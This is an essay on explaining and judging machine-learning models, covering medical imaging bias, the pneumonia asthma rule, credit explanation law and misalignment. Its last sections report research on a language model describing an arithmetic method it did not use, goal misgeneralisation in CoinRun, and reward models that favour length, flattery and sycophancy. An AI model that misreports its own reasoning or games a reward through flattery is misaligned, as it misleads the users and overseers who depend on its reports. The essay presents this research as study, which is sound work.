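Even if the labels are sound, experts may judge a model's features by a biased standard. Doctors assess knee osteoarthritis partly with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score from 0 to 4 that a radiologist gives the knee after looking at an X-ray. Its developers worked with white British populations in the 1950s. The grade also relies on bone changes, which appear only when the disease is advanced, according to *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis*.

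Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses. The difference matters for treatment, because an operation can only help with a problem in the knee.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study that trained a neural network mainly to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. As a secondary task, the network predicted radiologists' grades and other standard signs, which was meant to guide it towards medically sensible features. The researchers then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

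On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for the grade, 9.7 points of the gap remained. After they adjusted for the network's score instead, only 6.1 remained. They made the same comparison for income and education:

| Patients compared | Gap in reported pain | Share accounted for by the grade | Share accounted for by the network |
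|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. In many cases where the network gave a bad score to a knee with a low grade, the grade was probably the worse guide to the patient's pain. A radiologist who saw such a score might well have concluded that the network was using something irrelevant.

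The network may also have recognised patients' race from their X-rays and learned that Black patients report more pain. This could have shrunk the gap without revealing anything about knees. But the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. A version trained on data with no Black patients, which could not have learned to link being Black with reporting pain, still accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade. Networks trained on equally large datasets that included Black patients accounted for about 4.9 times as much as the grade. This improvement may have come from knee problems that are more common among Black patients, although recognition of race could have contributed.

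Nobody knows which features the network used. The researchers' heatmaps showed that it relied mainly on the right knee, but not on what in the knee. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention this as a limitation of the study, and it is one reason their own method has people describe the difference in words. Grote and Keeling add that the researchers offered no causal explanation of the extra pain.

If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to decide who might need a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that could qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. No trial has shown that the additional patients would benefit. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

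### Patients' reports are labels too

Using the patient's report instead of the radiologist's grade replaces one human judgement with another. Berger and Baria (2022), in *Assessing Pain Research*, review many influences on pain reports. People remember pain differently from how they rated it at the time. They may exaggerate it to qualify for treatment or play it down to make a good impression, and their answers vary with their mood, age, gender and culture. Most scales also make people rate their pain with evenly spaced numbers, although the experience does not increase evenly.

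These problems are more dangerous for the knee study if they correlate with something the X-ray shows. For example, patients who knew that a doctor had found severe damage might report more pain because of the diagnosis, and a network could then learn to treat that damage as more painful than it is. If some patients exaggerated for reasons unrelated to anything visible in an X-ray, the network could not have learned to predict the exaggeration, which would have made its predictions look less accurate.

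The patient's report is still the better label, because the study was meant to explain the pain patients experience. The grade measures that pain only indirectly, however carefully radiologists apply it. Grote and Keeling also describe research in which clinicians held false beliefs about Black patients, such as that their nerve endings are less sensitive. Training the network on clinicians' estimates of pain would therefore have risked building those beliefs into its predictions.

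### Seeing what one expects

A person can also misread an accurate explanation of a model trained on good labels. Ludwig and Mullainathan left themselves out of their experiment because they worried about this. They compare the altered faces to Rorschach inkblots, onto which people project their own ideas. If they had interpreted the faces themselves and concluded that grooming mattered, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from them.

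They therefore collected descriptions from people who had no stake in the result and had three research assistants sort them into categories. When one assistant linked a comment to a category, another agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for random sorting. People who had seen mostly different pairs of faces still often mentioned grooming. The most important check was the ratings of real mugshots, because a feature that people had only imagined would not have been associated with the network's predictions.

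These precautions protect against false descriptions better than against omissions. More than 60% of the participants did not mention grooming, even after practice with feedback. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the method cannot produce a concept that people do not yet have, so a reader who can recognise a tidy beard in an altered face may have no words for a feature that matters more.

Expectations can also affect whether people act on a model's output. Grote and Keeling describe an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants saw a computer's assessment of a defendant's risk and then made their own. For the same score, participants judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones. Grote and Keeling also cite research by Tschandl and colleagues in which inexperienced clinicians tended to rely too much on a computer's advice, while experts were more likely to keep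 their own diagnosis. An expert's confidence is helpful if the computer has learned a shortcut, but it does harm when it leads the expert to dismiss a a useful finding that they were never taught to look for.

These experiments dealt with scores and recommendations, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations. Adebayo and colleagues' test with dog breeds is more direct, but it examined whether people accept faulty models. It did not measure how often people reject a sound model because its explanation looks odd, an error the knee study suggests radiologists might make.

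### Do people ask more of machines than of one another?

Someone who objects to a network's use of face shape might never discover that a judge is using it too, because the reasons people give for their decisions may be incomplete or put together afterwards. Accepting such reasons from a judge while rejecting a model for using an odd feature may be a double standard.

Part of the case for this view comes from Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, which classes both human beings and neural networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow. A scientist could in principle describe every operation in a network, but the description would not help anyone understand why it refused a loan. A complete description of a judge's brain would be no more useful. Officials instead explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, such as a judge's belief that an offender was remorseful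 and desire to rehabilitate him.

Critics object that readable explanations of networks leave out how the network computes its answer. Zerilli replies that explanations of human decisions leave out just as much, and people still use them to assess whether a decision was justified. He thinks an explanation of an automated decision will often be good enough if it resembles those explanations in form and tracks what the system does, though he accepts that some cases call for a deeper one.

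The mugshot study suggests that people's accounts of a decision can fail to track behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff mentioned criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and the defendant's race, but nothing else about appearance. The researchers then showed them pairs of real mugshots and asked which defendant the judge was more likely to have detained. The staff's guesses were about as informative as the network's predictions, so they evidently used something in the faces that they had not mentioned.

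The staff and the network also seem to have used largely different information. Each explained about 1.7% of the variation in the judges' decisions in this small sample, and together they explained 3.4%, almost exactly the sum. So the staff were using something else in the same photographs, rather than just relying on grooming and face shape without realising it. Even after seeing the mugshots, few of them mentioned grooming, and only one mentioned anything like a heavy face.

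Flaws in human explanations don't justify asking less of models. If a judge's stated reasons omit the effect of the defendant's face, the explanation is faulty, and the same omission is just as much a fault in a model's explanation. There are also practical reasons to be stricter with models. Researchers can alter a face and rerun a network thousands of times, but they cannot ask a judge to decide the same case afresh with a better-groomed defendant. A county may also have many judges with different tendencies, whereas a single model would apply the same tendency to everyone. The comparison with people is a better reason to investigate human decisions too, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did.

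### The return of physiognomy

Even if people's sense of relevance is unreliable, that alone is a weak reason to defer to an accurate model when its features look absurd. The same argument could defend physiognomy, the old practice of judging a person's character from their face. Its practitioners also claimed to have found patterns that sceptics were too prejudiced to accept. A neural network could make such claims look more rigorous, because it would be trained on a large dataset and could score well on held-out cases.

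The mugshot study shows how easily this could happen. Ludwig and Mullainathan say they are not claiming that faces predict what defendants do, an idea they liken to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. But in their data, the mugshot score was associated with rearrest among released defendants, and the association hardly weakened when they controlled for demographics and the other known features. A less careful researcher could have trained a network on rearrests and claimed that it recognised criminals by their faces.

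Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that an arrest is a decision by the police, who may react to a face as a judge does. Their experiment with ordinary people makes this more plausible, since participants treated thinner-faced and scruffier defendants more harshly even though the researchers had altered the faces at random. If police officers everywhere shared this tendency, a network trained on arrests would predict arrests well in any city. Its success would show that people with certain faces are more likely to be arrested, but not whether they commit more crimes.

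The objection is therefore strongest when the person who produces the label can see the feature and react to it, as police officers and judges can when they see a defendant's face. In the heart study, by contrast, the label was whether the patient had died, and nobody judged that from a slurred spike in an old ECG. The knee study falls in between, because patients do not rate their pain by looking at their X-rays, but what a doctor has told them about the X-ray may affect the rating.

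## Features that predict correctly but should not decide

A network trained on arrests would partly be predicting how police officers react to faces. Death is a much more reliable label than arrest, but a feature that correctly predicts who will die can still be dangerous to use when deciding treatment. Researchers found this in the 1990s when they tried to predict deaths from pneumonia.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

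*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients.

The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk for people with pneumonia. But they thought the rule linking asthma to lower risk probably described a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.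 A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the weight and change it.

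### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

The models were answering a different question from the one the hospitals needed to answer. A model trained on past records estimates the risk of death for patients with features *x* who receive whatever treatment such patients usually receive:

P(death | *x*) = Σ P(*t* | *x*) × P(death | *x*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the possible treatments *t*. To decide whether to admit someone, a doctor needs to compare that person's risk under each treatment.

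Suppose a hospital has admitted every pneumonia patient so far, and has put those with asthma in intensive care. The figures in this table are invented:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death when admitted, as in the records | 5% | 11% |
| Risk of death if sent home | 25% | 13% |
| Reduction in risk from admission | 20 points | 2 points |

A model trained on these records would correctly predict risks of 5% for the asthma patients and 11% for the others. If the hospital used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it would start with the asthma patients. Sending home 1,000 of them would raise deaths from 50 to 250. Sending home 1,000 of the other patients would raise deaths only from 110 to 130.

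More records of the same kind would not help, because they contain no asthma patients who went home. Even if they contained a few, doctors might have sent home only the mildest cases, which would make staying at home look safer than it is. Assigning treatment at random would avoid this problem, but Caruana and colleagues point out that doing so is usually unethical.

As with chest drains, testing at other hospitals might not expose the danger, because doctors there probably treat asthma patients aggressively too. The prediction would become inaccurate only when hospitals acted on it. Asthma looks like a sensible feature to use because it is on the patient's record before treatment begins, whereas a drain appears only afterward.

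Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer type of model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. On data from 14,199 patients, it had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, a more complex method (0.846). It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns nobody had noticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

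Doctors can edit such a model by deleting the asthma curve, which treats asthma as harmless, or by redrawing it, which requires someone to choose a number from medical knowledge. Neither edit supplies the missing information about what happens to asthma patients at home. If developers instead removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, it might recover part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing.

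### Race in medical images

Asthma is labelled in a patient's record, but models can also pick up sensitive information that nobody entered and nobody can see, which is much harder to control. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks had AUROC scores between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally believe that people cannot identify a patient's race from these images.

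The researchers tested several possible explanations by trying to predict race from other information alone, or from altered X-rays:

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, evened out | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of these came close to explaining the result. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. They still performed well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. Heatmaps didn't consistently highlight any region, and the networks still scored at least 0.67 when the researchers covered the regions the heatmaps highlighted.

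When the researchers trained a network on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the table suggests, although balancing the groups may also have lowered the score by leaving fewer images for training.

Later work partly explains this by how hospitals take and process the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a model can identify race from the number of pixels at each brightness, regardless of the shapes they form. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) review this work in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* and report that a model can do this. They also report that Lotter (2024) found that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray,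 greatly help models recognize race. Lotter found that correcting for these settings reduced racial differences in missed diagnoses.

If staff X-ray patients of one race more often in bed, for example, the angle of the image becomes a clue to race. Lotter's finding casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that two of their hospitals imaged everyone in the same way. But settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks could still recognise race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

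### Does a diagnostic model use race?

The ability to recognise race does not prove that a model uses race to diagnose disease, just as the ability to identify a hospital did not prove that the earlier networks used it. One reason for concern is that diagnostic models make different errors for different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that classifiers wrongly declared Black patients healthy more often than White ones. The same was true of Hispanic patients, women, young people and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Gichoya and colleagues inferred that models seem to use their ability to recognise race, but their own experiments did not test this.

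However, according to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues found that the differences tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Glocker's team also found that single-disease X-ray models contained about as much information about race as a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, with no training in diagnosis.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the question on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or to recognise a healthy chest. To measure how much information each model had retained about a patient's race, sex or age, they froze the part that extracts features from the image and trained a new final layer to predict that characteristic. They also calculated a "fairness gap", the difference between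 two groups in how often the model misses disease.

The gap between age groups was sometimes as large as 30 percentage points. Models that retained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the reported examples, but this correlation alone does not show that the models used the information. Some training methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts nearly closed the gap in Boston without making the models much less accurate overall, which is better evidence that shortcuts were contributing to the gap.

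### Fair in one hospital, unfair in the next

The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a demographic characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere. Accuracy carried over much more reliably.

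A model can become unfair at a new hospital because its performance falls more for one group than another. One model trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, the error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Yang and colleagues then looked for a way to choose a model without data from the new hospital. Choosing the model that retained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This supports removing the information, but mostly for age and sex, because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded race. Just 8 of the 42 comparisons involved race, alone or combined with sex.

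Sutariya and Petersen tried simpler changes to the images. They either blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, or cropped the picture to a rectangle around the lungs. After training models on Boston X-rays, they tested them on Stanford's:

| Image | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
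| Everything but the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race, but it made the diagnoses worse and did not reduce the difference between groups. Cropping did better on the Stanford images but slightly increased the difference on the Boston images. So a developer cannot assume that removing information about race will reduce the difference between racial groups.

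Equalising error rates between groups can also make a model's risk estimates less accurate. Suppose a disease is rarer in one group, and the model's estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual rates in each group. When an X-ray is ambiguous, the model will give a patient from that group a lower risk. With a single cut-off for further tests, it will then tend to miss more of that group's cases. To equalise the miss rates, some estimates would have to move away from the actual rates. Yang and colleagues observed this conflict in their models for recognising a healthy chest, where smaller gaps in error rates went with larger differences in calibration.

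Whether race should affect a diagnosis therefore depends partly on why it is associated with the disease. Yang and colleagues accept that a model may need to use a demographic characteristic that directly affects a disease, as sex affects breast cancer. But race may predict disease only indirectly, for example through differences in income, and that association can vary between places and over time. If the diagnoses in the records reflect doctors' biases, using race could also make a model look more accurate while it missed disease in Black patients.

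### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

The doctors could judge the asthma rule because they already knew a lot about asthma. Other patterns in Caruana and colleagues' newer model were harder to judge. Its curve for age showed the risk of death jumping at 67 and 86. The researchers suggested that the first jump might reflect changes in insurance and activity at retirement, and that the second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, though the second could also have been an error in the model. It was therefore unclear whether a hospital should rely on the curve, even though it was easy to read.

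Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish between "inscrutable" and "nonintuitive" models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow. A basic test is whether someone can work out in their head what the model would do with a given input. An inscrutable model may combine hundreds of variables, or its output may rise and fall erratically as one input increases.

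A nonintuitive model may be simple enough to pass that test, but people cannot think of a sensible reason for the relationship it relies on. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" only for cases in which intuition gives no guidance at all. That excludes the asthma rule, which makes sense once someone mentions intensive care.

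Using a simpler model or a good attribution can show what the model does, but not why breakfast fruit would predict a taste in shoes or whether anyone should use that correlation. Requiring causes instead of correlations may not help either, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

Selbst and Barocas argue that when people read an explanation of a model, they usually judge the model by intuition, often without realising it. They see which features it uses and ask whether those features seem reasonable. This works for obviously good or bad rules. But developers often use machine learning because it can find true patterns nobody would have imagined, and intuition is little help in judging those. Intuition can also mislead people. Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people who overrule a statistical formula are wrong more often than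 right.

Their alternative is to examine how developers made the model. A finished model does not show which options its developers considered and rejected, or what constraints they worked under. If developers document these choices and constraints, others can judge whether they took enough care, even when nobody can explain a particular rule.

For the pneumonia model, useful documents would have recorded how hospitals treated the patients and what decision the prediction was meant to inform. For an X-ray classifier, they would include error rates for each racial group and name the hospitals where the developers measured them. But careful developers can still overlook a problem, as happened on the pneumonia project, where nobody thought to ask about asthma until they read the rule. Selbst and Barocas consider explanations necessary but not sufficient, and do not propose to replace them.

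### When the true reason for a refusal looks odd

United States law addresses lenders whose reasons look irrelevant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons, either automatically or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not allow the lender to say only that the applicant's credit score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant.

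The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars about how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In 2022, it said that a lender could not excuse itself on the grounds that its model was too complicated to explain. In 2023, it said that if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason to give.

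The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the 2023 circular at the same time (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). According to a summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not use the notice to dispute the content of any of the documents. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on what that means when they use an algorithm.

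A further change took effect on 21 July 2026. The summary of CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects. One is disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention race or another protected characteristic still puts one group at a disadvantage. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, explains that the new rule treats disparate impact as outside the Act. Under the new rule, applicants could not use this Act to challenge a lender's use of the age of their car merely because it disadvantaged one racial group. The summary does not list the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants, and applicants can still find out that the age of their car counted against them.

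The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation had to be clear enough to show which personal data the assessment had used and how.

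A company would not satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Researchers do something similar when they edit one feature and rerun the model. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The explanation is meant to help people contest a decision, but its accuracy does not by itself make a strange rule acceptable.

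Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a person made the final decision. It covers most credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it might cover a modern version of the pneumonia model. It generally does not cover X-ray classifiers that the Act regulates only as medical devices.

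Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements but relies on their definition of a high-risk system, so postponing that definition could delay the right in practice even if Article 86's own date did not change.

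## Whether an unexpected feature shows that a model is misaligned

A rejected loan applicant who learns that the age of their car counted against them may suspect something is wrong with the lender's model. AI developers who find a model using a strange feature sometimes go further and conclude that the model is misaligned, meaning that the rule or goal it learned does not match what its developers or users intend.

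### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The developers intended the model to follow a certain rule.
2. The model uses a feature that has no place in that rule.
3. A model that does this will depart from what the developers intended in cases that matter.
4. So the model is misaligned.

Developers often want correct sums or diagnoses and do not mind how the model produces them, so an odd feature alone does not conflict with their intentions. In other cases the method matters too. A county might object to a model that bases its predictions about defendants on their faces, even if those predictions are accurate.

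The developers' own training objective may also have rewarded the model for using the feature. For example, the mugshot network's labels rewarded it for using grooming, so the fault was in the choice of labels.

The claim about cases that matter is the hardest to establish. Let *g*(*x*) be the output the developers would want for an input *x*, and *f*(*x*) the model's actual output. The expected cost of the mismatch is

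Σ P(*x*) × C(*x*),

where the sum runs over the inputs for which *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*), P(*x*) is how often each comes up in use, and C(*x*) is the cost of getting it wrong. An explanation of how the model computes *f* does not show whether there are any such inputs. Two very different methods can give the same answer every time.

### An odd way to add

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two pathways in parallel, rather than recalling a memorised answer or using the method children learn at school. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92. The other computes the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95.

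This method can be perfectly reliable, even if a teacher might find it strange. Suppose the model chooses the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the answer will be right whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. As long as the estimates are that good, the method gives the same answers as the school method, and a developer who only wants correct sums has no reason to object.

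When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way to do it. The school method sounded right as an explanation, but Claude hadn't used it, and the faithful explanation sounded odd.

Other shortcuts for addition do lead to errors. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models use a rule that looks only one digit ahead. A model that writes its answer from left to right must produce each digit before computing those to its right. In 347 + 256, the hundreds add up to 5 and the tens to 9. Whether to carry 1 into the hundreds depends on the units, which are two places away, so a model using this rule can get the hundreds digit wrong.

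For two numbers with random digits, the next column leaves the carry uncertain 10% of the time, when its digits add up to exactly 9. With four numbers, the carry from the units into the tens can be anything from 0 to 3, and it is uncertain 30% of the time. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for several. The rule might be good enough for a model that only adds two prices at a time, but not for one that totals invoices.

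### Bible verses and decimal numbers

In 2024, several language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a research organisation, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found activity linked to Bible verses. The link makes some sense, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly.

Later work on the same model suggests that the verses are not the whole explanation. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the model was wrong every time when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, and right every time with a simpler one. Sandoval then swapped the output of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in one of the model's 32 layers. Replacing their output under the question-and-answer layout with their output under the simpler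 one removed the error, and the reverse swap produced it.

Each result comes from repeating one question 1,000 times, which is much weaker evidence than asking 1,000 different questions. When Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers with the question-and-answer layout, the model made errors on only two, and the repair worked for one of those.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes such errors to tokenisation, the way models divide text into pieces. A model may split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", then treat it as larger than 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9. But Sandoval's model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both layouts, although 12 is larger than 7 and verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7. So neither tokenisation nor verse numbers can fully explain when the model errs.

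The argument for misalignment is stronger here than it was for addition. The developers presumably wanted the model to compare decimals by size, the order of Bible verses is irrelevant to that comparison, and the answer was wrong. But "misaligned" may still be misleading, because the model made a mistake in arithmetic and nothing suggests that it was pursuing some other goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

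In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of a model that learned the wrong goal. They trained an agent, a model that chooses actions, to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

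The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

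An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that only chose at random between ways of moving right got it in 55.5%.

The agent could have learned to move right or to find the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. However, the "critic", the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals.

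More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

It is not always clear which goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the developers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things. The training reward fits both goals, and if the developers had never considered which one they wanted, the agent would not have violated their intentions.

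### A bad objective or a badly generalised goal

An agent could also run past the coin if its developers had rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end of the level because they assumed the coin would always be there. The agent would behave in the same way, but the fault would be in the reward.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward used in training:

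| | Reward for touching the coin | Reward for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does when the coin moves | Runs past it | Runs past it |
| Score on the training reward | Low | High |
| Fault | Wrongly generalised goal | Badly specified objective |
| Remedy | Vary the coin's position in training | Change the reward |

Varying the coin's position would not help the agent in the right-hand column, because it would still earn the full reward by running to the end. An attribution might not distinguish the two agents, since it could highlight the wall for both.

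The image classifiers that learned hospital markers resemble the agent in the middle column. Their labels were mostly sound, but the training data did not separate the disease from the marker. The mugshot network resembles the agent in the right column because its labels were the problem.

### Reward models that prefer length and flattery

Both faults can arise when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

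1/(1 + e^−(*r₁* − *r₂*)),

where *r₁* and *r₂* are the reward model's scores. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to write responses that get high scores.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges. They rewrote responses to be longer, more technical, more flattering, vaguer or formatted as lists, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of responses, three people to a pair.

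The reward models chose the response with a list in 89.5% of comparisons and the longer response in 60.1%. Across all the features, their choices differed from those of the majority of people 39.4% of the time. Lists were the models' strongest preference, but their choices differed from people's in only about 15% of the list comparisons, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

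The training data help explain the preference for jargon. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in responses that were good for other reasons. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the features separately, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with these features on average (−0.12), while a reward model's choices correlated positively (0.36).

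In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that similar problems persist in some of the best open reward models. They gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one that was either short (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model gave higher scores to the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

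All five reward models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for sounding certain when it should not.

For each of many prompts, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares 64 responses that agree with a mistaken user and 64 that correct the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on a substantial share of the prompts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can favour.

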